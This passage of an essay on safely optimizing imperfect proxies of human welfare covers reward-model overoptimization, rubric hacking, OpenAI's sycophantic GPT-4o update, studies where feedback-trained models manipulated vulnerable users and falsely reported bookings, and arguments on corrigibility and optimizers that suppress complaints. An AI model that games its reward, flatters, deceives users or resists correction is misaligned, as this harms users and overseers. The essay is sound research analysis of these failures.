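Developers often train language models to give answers that score highly with a reward model, which is built from people's comparisons of answers. Measuring how far this can safely go would require people to judge an enormous number of answers, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the true value and used its comparisons of answers to train smaller reward models as proxies.

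They then optimized the proxy in two ways. One was best-of-*n* sampling, with up to 60,000 answers to choose from. The other was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model towards higher-scoring answers. With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the true value rose and then fell. Two curves fitted the true value well:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

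*R* is the gain in true value over the original system. The distance *d* measures how far optimization has moved the system, and is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized system's answers and the original's. The constant α reflects the early benefit, and β reflects how quickly errors in the proxy reduce that benefit. For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

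| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 3.24 | 0.61 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

In this example the system does best when it chooses from about 150 answers. When it chooses from 24 million, its choice is on average no better than an answer picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-*n* after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

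Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues think it happened mainly because optimization produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score answers containing apologies highly.

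Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback during optimization should help too. For *k* rounds of retraining, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. They didn't test this prediction, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows the decline and that each further round gains less.

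The true value in this experiment was only predicted approval. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people may approve of answers that only appear to give them what they want, and their curves don't measure any harm this causes.

### The same pattern in newer models

Some developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits the results of this method, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true value.

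Another common method gives an AI judge a checklist for each question and rewards the model being trained for each item its answer satisfies. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B this way on medical questions, using the cheap model GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to a separate set of difficult medical questions, using checklists written by doctors.

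Both judges' scores rose for about 240 steps. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak within 600 steps. The stronger judge makes mistakes too, but a constant bias in its grading could not make its scores fall while the other judge's rose. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model learned shortcuts that satisfy many checklists at once. For instance, starting every answer with a tidy bulleted summary makes each one look well organized, regardless of its content.

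How much more optimization can a proxy withstand if people provide more feedback? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit from a simplified model and tested it with a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of people. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons people provide and *K* is the divergence the developers allow. If *K* is much larger than log *M*, more optimization brings no further benefit and may do harm. More feedback raises the limit, but slowly. If the gain is proportional to √log *M*, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40%, and doubling it would take about 130 billion.

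The same pattern held when random errors reversed about a third of the comparisons. This is reassuring about individual raters' lapses, but the experiment did not include mistakes that most raters share.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that, depending on the errors, true value can fall first and then recover, rather than rise and then fall. It also describes a change to a system's instructions that raised the score for its explanations from 23% to 80%. The system had learned to copy the expected wording and was no better at finding defects.

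### A flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025 something similar happened to ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to its underlying model, GPT-4o, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

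The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company did not say how much each change contributed or how strongly it had optimized for the new reward. In an earlier post, quoted by Willison (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

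OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It sided with the users, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI's staff judged the update's true value by comparing the model's behaviour with the company's written principles after seeing how people used it. Nobody has measured whether the update made users' lives worse. But the case shows that a version can pass a trial that measures only whether people like it, even if its developers consider it harmful.

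### Different treatment for susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a model can learn to reserve its worst behaviour for a few people, which is harder to notice than flattery that everybody receives. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users until the ratings stopped improving. In most of the tests, another language model judged whether the answers were harmful.

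In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and others rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In another setting, a booking tool failed and users couldn't see the failure. The model learned to tell them that it had booked their tickets.

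Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the change. In the 2% case, the model scored the same on them as before training. The researchers chose the 2% figure rather than estimating it, but 2% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 would have been 10 million people.

These experiments involved no real users, and the researchers designed the ratings to be exploitable. The models are also now old, and the largest had 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, which found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who rate their answers to factual and programming questions.

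### Advice about somebody else

When a user asks on behalf of someone else, pleasing the user can conflict with helping that person. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues tested this in October 2026, in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, with 450 invented cases based on clinical guidance. A simulated caregiver asked about an elderly parent, a child or an animal. In some conversations the caregiver just asked questions, and in others they kept requesting a treatment that was worse for the patient. An AI judge compared the advice with the clinical evidence for up to five rounds.

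The table shows how often the model gave inappropriate advice by the fifth round, counting only cases in which its first answer to a neutral question was appropriate.

| Model | Caregiver stated no preference | Caregiver wanted worse care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
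| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Most of the models gave good advice at first but later gave in to caregivers who wanted worse care. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of cases in its first answer and in 42% by its second. In one conversation, it offered unnecessary acid-reducing medicine for a baby who was spitting up, while still mentioning the medical objections.

In 112 of the cases about elderly people, the patient could plausibly have asked for advice directly. In these cases, a request for worse care raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 35.4 percentage points when it came from the patient and by 33.4 points when it came from an adult child, which was not a statistically significant difference. Patients may have their own reasons for accepting worse treatment, but a son who finds a treatment inconvenient has a much weaker claim to refuse it for his mother. When the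 caregiver wanted worse care, the models asked about the patient's wishes, or advised checking them, in fewer than a fifth of the answers the researchers examined.

The rates in the table are probably too high. Two medical trainees reviewed a sample of conversations and found that a request for worse care raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 17 to 20 percentage points, compared with 47 according to the AI judge. The study also doesn't establish that training on approval caused the failures, because Mishra and colleagues tested finished models and did not vary their training. They also didn't test doctors, who may give in to persistent relatives too.

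### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies have long optimized for people's reactions on a large scale. In 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than when it showed the newest posts first.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues checked whether Twitter's ranking showed people what they wanted to see. They collected the first ten posts that the ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated each post on whether they wanted to see other posts like it.

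Overall, users rated the posts chosen by the ranking slightly higher than the newest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political posts it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political posts among the newest ones. The posts chosen by the ranking also expressed much more anger and made users feel worse about their political opponents. They made users feel a little happier too, so the ranking seems to have favoured strong emotions in general.

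Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly 20 posts per user by what the user had said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and hostile, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. It contained about as many attacks on opponents as Twitter's ranking did. Ranking by what people said they wanted therefore reduced hostility but may have created an echo chamber, at least with so few posts to choose from.

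The study measured what people wanted to see and how posts made them feel at the time, but not how their lives went. Other researchers spent up to three months changing how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts, and found no significant effect on hostility between political groups.

### Where optimizing for approval helped

Most of these systems improved before anything went wrong. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, moderate optimization improved the answers by the measure that stood in for true value. Thumbs-down ratings are also useful, and OpenAI notes that they usually mean something has gone wrong. So an imperfect proxy can be well worth optimizing, as the mathematics of selection also suggests.

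But these successes are weak evidence that a welfare model would be safe to optimize. They mostly involve single answers that someone can judge within minutes. The woman deciding whether to retrain won't know for a year or more whether the advice was good, and the ministry might not learn a policy's effects for a decade. Success was also usually measured by another judge's opinion of the answer, which can't reveal mistakes that both judges share.

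The failures are not conclusive either, because approval is a cruder target than well-being. A reasonably accurate welfare model would give a low score to encouraging someone to take drugs, however much the user liked the answer. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, language models recognized that kind of harm easily, so the researchers tried using one to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. A welfare model would presumably miss some kinds of harm too, and optimization would tend to produce those kinds.

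### Changing what people want

An optimizer that maximizes satisfaction can succeed by giving people what they want or by making them want something easier to provide. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose recommendation system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, and he would rate the first one at −100. But seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would rate each later one at 100. If leaving him alone scores 0 each time, then over ten rounds

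total score for conspiracy theories = −100 + 9 × 100 = 800

A system that maximizes Bob's ratings over ten rounds will therefore convert him. Each rating accurately reflects what he wants at the time, and a system with a perfect model of his preferences at each moment would make the same recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for cases in which a person's preferences can change permanently. If the changed person would give higher ratings on average than the original person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Planning only one step ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. For instance, misleading headlines attract clicks today and make people distrust the site later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid them.

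Using the person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would try to keep him that way even if he later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for such a system, and each could either reward influence that people might object to or make the system so cautious that it would often do nothing.

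This theoretical argument doesn't show how strongly real systems influence people's preferences. The null results from Facebook and Instagram suggest that some kinds of influence are weak, at least over a few months. However, the ministry's assistant would have more direct methods. It could raise reported life satisfaction by having job advisers persuade unemployed people to expect less from life. If those people really became content, a model of life satisfaction would score this as a success.

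People also influence each other's wishes. For example, a husband may talk his wife out of an ambition because it is inconvenient for him. But he can try only a few arguments, and she has friends who may disagree with him. A system that learns from millions of conversations can discover which approach works on which kind of person, even if nobody intended it to.

### One error for everyone

When many people rely on one model, its mistakes also reach all of them. Suppose each of ten employers has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a suitable applicant. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about 6 in a million. If they all use one screening program with the same error rate, the chance is 30%.

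Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared hiring program may not choose better people overall, even when it is more accurate than each employer. In their model, two firms take turns hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses a shared algorithm's ranking, then hires the highest-ranked person still available.

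Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, and the rankings contain random errors that follow the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. The table compares human rankings, which put the best candidate first 57% of the time, with an algorithm's rankings, which do so 60% of the time.

| | Average value of first choice | Average total value of both hires |
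|---|---|---|
| Each firm ranks the candidates itself | 1.43 | 2.48 |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 1.47 | 2.47 |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, they hire slightly worse people in total, because the second firm has to take the next name on the same flawed list. If the second firm ranked the candidates itself, it might spot someone the algorithm had underrated.

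The loss in this example is tiny, and it would disappear if the algorithm were somewhat more accurate. For a related model of hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proved a limit on the loss and concluded that a shared algorithm doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. People whom the algorithm misjudges could still be seriously harmed, since they have nowhere else to apply.

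Relying on one model also makes errors easier to correct. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o for all its users in about a day, and nobody could change the advice of millions of husbands that quickly. But somebody has to notice the error first, which took OpenAI two days after the full release and could take much longer if the error affected only 2% of users.

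## If people can care for each other with imperfect knowledge, why not a machine?

Approval is a crude target, and a future machine could act on a much better estimate of what is good for people. The main reason to think this estimate needn't be perfect is that people look after one another fairly well with imperfect estimates of their own. Some writers on AI conclude that a machine with similar accuracy would be safe. Others reply that people are safe with each other for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

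### The case that close is good enough

Grace argues that "human values" are a range rather than a single set. Two thoughtful people would probably still disagree however long they reflected, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If a machine's values fell within this range, the future it shaped should be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other person. Grace admits that this could still be a great loss to someone whose own values would have led to a much better future, but that person has as much reason to worry about other people as about machines.

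She also thinks machines may get close to human values. A model's errors shrink as it learns from more examples, and if people learn their values from examples too, the machine's errors might be no larger than the differences between people. In her analogy, a child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but image models trained on photographs almost never do. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learned from a huge number of examples probably wouldn't. Grace makes an exception for a machine that understood it was in training and only pretended to have the intended goal, because its real values could be almost anything.

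It matters a great deal whether a value is missing or just slightly off. Suppose a person has 100 units of resources to divide between comfort (*x*) and company (*y*), and needs both for life to go well:

*V* = √(*x* × *y*)

A machine puts a weight of *a* on comfort and 1 − *a* on company, and maximizes

*U* = *x*^*a* × *y*^(1 − *a*)

It will spend 100*a* units on comfort and the rest on company. The correct weight is 0.5.

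| Weight on comfort | Units of company | True value | Loss compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 50.0 | 0% |
| 0.60 | 40 | 49.0 | 2% |
| 0.75 | 25 | 43.3 | 13% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 21.8 | 56% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.0 | 100% |

A machine that overrates comfort by a fifth does almost no harm, while one that ignores company makes life worthless. The examples in *Value is Fragile* resemble the bottom row. Besides the mind that never gets bored, Yudkowsky imagined one that feels as if it is making discoveries and finding love, and enjoys this, without doing either, and one that makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience. Grace argues that learning from data is more likely to produce errors like those near the top.

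Another argument starts with a man who trusts his brother. The brother cares about him but has an imperfect idea of what he wants. Suppose the brother became superintelligent and took over the world. The man might object to any dictator, but he would probably still expect the future to contain a lot that he valued. If sufficient intelligence always turned imperfect care into disaster, he would have to believe either that his brother's care was already perfect or that his brother would create a worthless future. Neither seems plausible, so perhaps a superintelligence that cares imperfectly would not always cause disaster. The alignment researcher who wrote this argument in 2022 later called his presentation somewhat confused.

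Nobody has ever seen a brother become superintelligent, and people predict even their own feelings about ordinary events poorly, so their confidence about how a relative would use unlimited power is weak evidence. This is a better reply than saying that evolution made people care about their relatives and didn't do the same for machines. Evolution explains where the brother's care came from, but not why its imperfections would do so little harm.

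The researcher also conceded that if he rated an astronomical number of plans for improving himself and followed the one with the highest rating, the result might be worse than doing nothing. He said he would avoid this because he knows it is a bad way to choose. So the argument supports trusting an imperfect carer who knows when not to rely on their own estimates, which is different from an optimizer that always picks the highest-rated plan.

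### Knowing what people want and wanting it

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes any outcome its user specifies more likely. The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. Forbidding explosions doesn't help, because she then falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

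Language models easily understand what users mean, and some readers took this as proof that Yudkowsky had been wrong. In a note added in 2024, he replied that the story had always been about how much would have to go into a machine's goals, not about what a machine could understand or predict.

Barnett grants that understanding what people value is different from caring about it, but he thinks understanding was supposed to be part of the problem. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he says instructions can fail because they leave out something you wanted or because the person receiving them doesn't want to obey. He reads Yudkowsky and his colleagues as expecting both problems to be hard, and he thinks language models have made good progress on the first. He considers it important that the models state their judgments when asked, since a machine that knew what people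 valued might still lie about it or say nothing.

Critics of this argument point out that a program could also phone a random person and ask what is good. That program would have human-level judgment, but nobody would think it had solved much. A language model has the obvious advantage of making many more judgments, quickly and cheaply. The labour ministry could use one to score a hundred thousand policies, which it couldn't do by phone, but human-level judgment is least tested for that kind of use.

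A machine that makes good judgments may not act on them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) quotes Yudkowsky's reason for doubt, which is that experience tends to correct a machine's false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but does not similarly correct a goal that matches the intended one during training and differs elsewhere.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might only be predicting moral answers without caring about morality. He finds it more plausible that its good behaviour will carry over to new situations, as we would expect of a person who behaved the same way. We judge people's motives this way, and it would be odd to count a machine's bad conduct as evidence of its motives but ignore its good conduct. But conduct is better evidence of how a machine will act in situations like those already observed than of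 how it would act if nothing constrained it.

Even a machine that sincerely wanted to help would have to rely on its welfare model. Suppose the machine in the table gives comfort and company exactly the right weights but can't tell real company from an artificial substitute, which costs a tenth as much and is worth nothing to the person. No substitutes existed when people tested the machine, so it has never made a mistake. It now spends 50 units on comfort and 50 on the substitute, getting 500 units of the substitute. The score rises from 50 to 158, but the true value falls to zero.

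Yudkowsky now seems to worry more about errors of this kind. In an essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Carlsmith quotes a comment by Yudkowsky that the book doesn't lean heavily on the old fragility argument. Yudkowsky thinks current methods are too poor to produce a machine that shares all our values except one or two. He expects machines to get some values roughly right in training, but in a way that leaves the outcome they rate highest far from what anyone intended.

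This weakens Grace's analogy with faces. The image models she describes produce typical faces, whereas an optimizer searches for whatever scores highest. Carlsmith similarly suspects that creating the most cat-like image possible requires a more accurate concept of a cat than recognizing cats in new photographs does. Current image models produce sensible pictures when asked for the most cat-like image, but Carlsmith leans towards a harder test, which is to search directly for the image that a classifier rates as most certainly a cat. A classifier that reliably recognizes ordinary cats can still misjudge specially constructed images in ways no human would.

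### Would people be safe from one another?

If slightly wrong values are fatal, it isn't clear why people should trust each other. The most general argument for fragility is that two measures of value can agree in familiar cases but disagree in extreme ones. Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't specific to machines.

Some of his friends, for instance, would be happy with a future of blissful experiences inside a simulation, which Yudkowsky counts as losing almost everything. Someone who wants to maximize happiness and someone who only wants to minimize suffering will agree about most charities, but given control of the galaxies, the first would fill them with bliss and the second might prefer them empty. The argument could even give a person reason to oppose their own future self, since reading a book or falling in love may slightly change what they value.

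One could conclude that the premise is wrong because it counts against people who would create good futures. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this view, since he thinks a great many people would do far better than a machine with an arbitrary goal. One could also conclude that nobody should have that much power. Both conclusions can be true, because a future under a well-meaning dictator might be much better than worthless and still much worse than one in which people could disagree with the dictator.

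The economist Robin Hanson argues for the first conclusion in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). As he reads Yudkowsky and Soares, they argue that we can learn almost nothing from a mind's training about what it will want once its circumstances change, so powerful machines will want strange things and kill us to get them. Hanson objects that culture will also change our descendants in unpredictable ways, so the same reasoning would imply that they too will lead joyless lives and kill anyone weaker. A commenter replies that people who value joy can deliberately raise children who value it, just as engineers can improve engines even though most ways of putting iron together don't make a good one.

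The reply is a good argument against leaving values to chance. But developers have some control over what an AI system learns, because they choose the training examples and correct bad behaviour. Training is still less precise than designing an engine, since developers don't know exactly what the system learns from those examples and corrections. Much then depends on how different the resulting minds are from ours, and Carlsmith accepts that AI systems differ from people far more than people differ from one another.

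People also live with strangers whose values differ from theirs without much trouble. A commenter on Carlsmith's earlier essay notes that population growth adds such strangers and reduces everyone's share of power, yet few of us would be better off in a world with a tenth as many people. This may be because strangers trade with us and obey laws. Carlsmith stresses that people have never all wanted the same things. They get along partly because no individual is strong enough to impose their idea of the best possible world, so nobody has had to live in one.

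### What protects people besides accuracy

A husband's mistakes about his wife usually do little damage, even when his judgment is poor. He controls only part of one household's time and money. He considers three or four options, most of which other couples have tried. His wife can object, refuse or leave. And if he loves her, he would rather find out that he is wrong than go on making her unhappy.

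The speed of correction alone can make a large difference. Suppose each of three million husbands makes a decision with a 30% chance of being wrong, and it takes four weeks for his wife to notice and change it. The ministry introduces one policy for three million people, also with a 30% chance of being wrong, but takes two years to reverse a mistake. Then

expected harm from the husbands = 3 million × 0.3 × 4 = 3.6 million person-weeks

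expected harm from the policy = 3 million × 0.3 × 104 = 93.6 million person-weeks

The policy does 26 times as much harm with exactly the same accuracy, even if each mistake is equally bad for the person affected.

A strong optimizer would not keep all of these protections. It would first lose the protection of considering few options, because its strength comes from comparing very many.

Whether a machine's power stays limited depends on what people let it control, and perhaps on how capable it is. Grace notes that even very bad people mostly behave tolerably because it is in their interest, but she suspects that incentives would restrain a more capable machine less. Having many machines instead of one may not help, because, as Carlsmith observes, rival AI systems could balance one another's power and still exclude people if people were too weak to bargain. To protect people, some of the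 power would have to stay with them or with machines that cared about them.

Complaints can also fail as a safeguard because an optimizer can prevent them without fixing their causes. In Yudkowsky's story, the Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, which is supposed to stop the device from doing anything the user would regret. The device makes any future in which someone presses the button extremely unlikely, and when the user reaches for it, a burning beam falls on them first. The ministry's assistant would have a similar incentive if complaints lowered a policy's score. It could reduce complaints by treating people better, but also by making the complaint form longer. People who depend on unemployment benefit also can't leave the system as easily as a dissatisfied customer can leave a shop.

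The wish to be corrected is the hardest protection to replace, because without it a machine could work around the other protections. Suppose the assistant scores its own plan at 8 and expects officials who overrule it to choose a plan that it scores at 5. If it assumes its scores are correct, being overruled looks like a loss of 3 points. A considerate husband, by contrast, takes his wife's objection as evidence that his estimate was wrong.

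### When people have great power over others

Some people have great power over others, and the results are mixed. Parents have almost complete control over a baby, who can't leave or explain what is wrong, yet most babies do well. But a baby can cry, parents see the effects of what they do within hours, and relatives and doctors often step in. Parents also mostly choose among things that many other parents have tried.

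Relatives who decide for an unconscious patient get no such feedback, and in studies they misjudge the patient's wishes about a third of the time. Most of them presumably want to do what the patient would have wanted, so good intentions aren't enough to prevent these errors.

China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, shows how relying on a corrupted proxy can harm a whole country. Local officials reported harvests much larger than the real ones, and the state took grain from villages based on those reports. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him, which discouraged others from speaking up. Tens of millions of people starved. The government had pressured officials into exaggerating, and it punished people who could have corrected the mistake.

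Such disasters are not a fair test of imperfect care, because many dictators have cared more about power than about their subjects. A kinder ruler might have stopped at the first reports of hunger. But even a kind ruler would need to receive those reports and believe them, which is harder when people are afraid to send them.

### Must a safe machine have human-like motives?

In his response to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith largely accepts that value is fragile when a machine optimizes the long-term future extremely hard. But he argues that nobody needs to build such a machine, and that one that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power would be enough. AI researchers call a machine corrigible if, roughly, it lets people correct it or shut it down. Carlsmith thinks a corrigible machine could have fairly strange motives and still be safe.

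His reason is that a rule about actions works differently from a goal about outcomes. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action imaginable. Suppose one machine cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second machine may act oddly in unusual cases, but it doesn't follow that it will deceive people in the cases that matter. Similarly, we can trust two honest friends even if they disagree about what counts as a lie in far-fetched situations.

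Carlsmith also points out that giving a machine perfect values wouldn't keep people in control. The standard argument about power implies that a machine with exactly the right long-term goals would still have a reason to take over, because it could then do more good. A machine with a perfectly accurate model of welfare could therefore make its rule pleasant for people without giving them any say in it.

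But rules about actions also have problems. If developers forbid a machine to lie, it may find a harmful plan that involves no lies. A machine that gives the rule too little weight will break it when the stakes are high, and one that gives it too much may be too cautious to be useful. These problems arise because people also want machines to pursue ambitious goals, such as making money over ten years, and rules get in the way. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on machines that are smarter than people and have motives nobody understands. He hopes that less capable machines, which are easier to test and restrain, will help people find a better method before they rely on smarter ones.

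Corrigibility also leaves errors about well-being in place. If the ministry told an obedient assistant to find the policy with the highest predicted life satisfaction, the assistant would do so even if prediction errors had raised that policy's score. But the ministry could abandon the policy once it noticed any harm, because the assistant wouldn't resist.

### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides can accept that language models can predict people's moral judgments, and that people care for each other without perfect knowledge. One disagreement is about the errors that training leaves behind. Human-level accuracy may do much to make optimization safe if these errors are mostly like a slightly wrong weight on comfort, but good results on ordinary cases are little evidence of safety if they are mostly like the confusion between real and artificial company. Researchers could investigate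 this by searching for the options a model rates highest and asking people what they think of them, at least where people can still judge.

They also disagree about how hard machines will optimize. Grace expects many useful systems to pursue their goals only in familiar ways, partly because customers won't want a product that causes disasters. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine with many different desires will probably have at least one it can never fully satisfy, so it will always have a use for more resources. Carlsmith replies that a machine with such a desire still might not try to take over, if stronger motives or the risk of failure weigh against it.

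It is also unclear how much machines will have to act outside the situations in which people tested them. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent machine would constantly be in radically new situations because it would have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid much of this by increasing a machine's abilities only where it can do no serious harm, then retesting it before giving it more to do.

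If machines gain influence gradually, people will have time to discover some of the machines' mistakes. Grace suggested in 2019 that the outcome would then depend on whether people could correct machines faster than the machines' influence grew. A labour ministry willing to wait, for example, could try a policy in one town for two years before extending it to the whole country.

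## What safeguards could make human-level accuracy enough?

A ministry that tries a policy in one town first doesn't need as accurate a welfare model. An optimizer can also search less hard, ask people more questions or leave more decisions to them. All of these safeguards have drawbacks, and most need accurate knowledge of something else instead.

### Choosing at random from the better ordinary options

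Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization, a compromise between imitating people and maximizing a score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the method. The machine starts from a trusted range of actions, weighted for example by how likely officials would be to propose each one. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random, according to those weights, from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 1 it imitates the officials, and as *q* shrinks it favors high-scoring actions more strongly.

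With *q* = 0.01, the machine uses only the top 1% of the range, so each action there becomes 100 times as likely as before. In general, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely. If we multiply each action's probability by the harm it does and add up the results, we get

expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of the officials' ordinary choices

Suppose an ordinary choice causes a disaster one time in a million. With *q* = 0.01, the machine's choice causes a disaster at most one time in ten thousand, however wrong the scores are, even if every disastrous action is in the top 1%. Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher average score under the same limit on how much more likely any action can become.

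In the earlier example of 10,000 elderly patients, almost all did well with home visits or at a day centre, but the single case of permanent sedation scored highest even though it was worth 0.

| How the machine chooses | Chance of sedation | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the test cases | 0.01% | 6.60 |
| At random from the top half | 0.02% | 7.00 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1% | 6.93 |
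| At random from the top 0.1% | 10% | 6.30 |
| Takes the highest score | 100% | 0.00 |

A mild search does better than imitation, but a hard one does worse. The designer has to choose *q* without seeing the last column.

Quantilization also gives up some benefit when the scores are reasonably good. If scores and true values are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.42, a random choice from the top 1% is worth 1.12 standard deviations more than an average option, compared with 1.84 for the highest-scoring of 100,000 options.

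The guarantee weakens when the machine makes many decisions. If a harm requires three particular actions in a row, and each can become 100 times as likely, the sequence can become a million times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but it assumes that harms are independent.

Hidden benefits can also undermine the quantilizer's guarantee. Suppose one in a thousand of the officials' proposals does 1,000 units of harm that the score misses, and another one in a thousand does 1,000 units of good that it misses. These cancel out, so the officials' average hidden harm is zero. But if the harmful proposals all score in the top 1% and the beneficial ones don't, a quantilizer that picks at random from that 1% has an expected hidden harm of 100. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if hidden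 benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple computer games. In all three, they beat systems that maximized the given score, but they clearly beat imitation in only one. In pinball, the only game where the theory guaranteed anything, they did somewhat worse than imitation. *When to use quantilization* suggests the method suits tasks where doing modestly better than a person is enough. The labour ministry could perhaps use it to improve on its officials' usual proposals, but not to find a policy unlike anything they would propose.

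### Stopping before the true value falls

Another way to search less hard is to improve the machine's behaviour step by step and stop in time. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows when to stop.

Raising a proxy score tends to help until the machine reaches a limit on what it can do and has to start trading one thing for another. A walker who wants to go north, with a compass that may be wrong by up to 30 degrees, faces a similar problem. In an open field, following the compass always takes her further north. At a wall, she can only move along it, and the direction that best fits the compass may take her south.

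Let θ be the largest possible angle between the compass and true north, and φ the angle between the compass and the walker's path. She can't be going south as long as φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ ≥ sin θ. Since cos φ is also how fast she moves in the compass direction relative to her full speed, the machine should stop when

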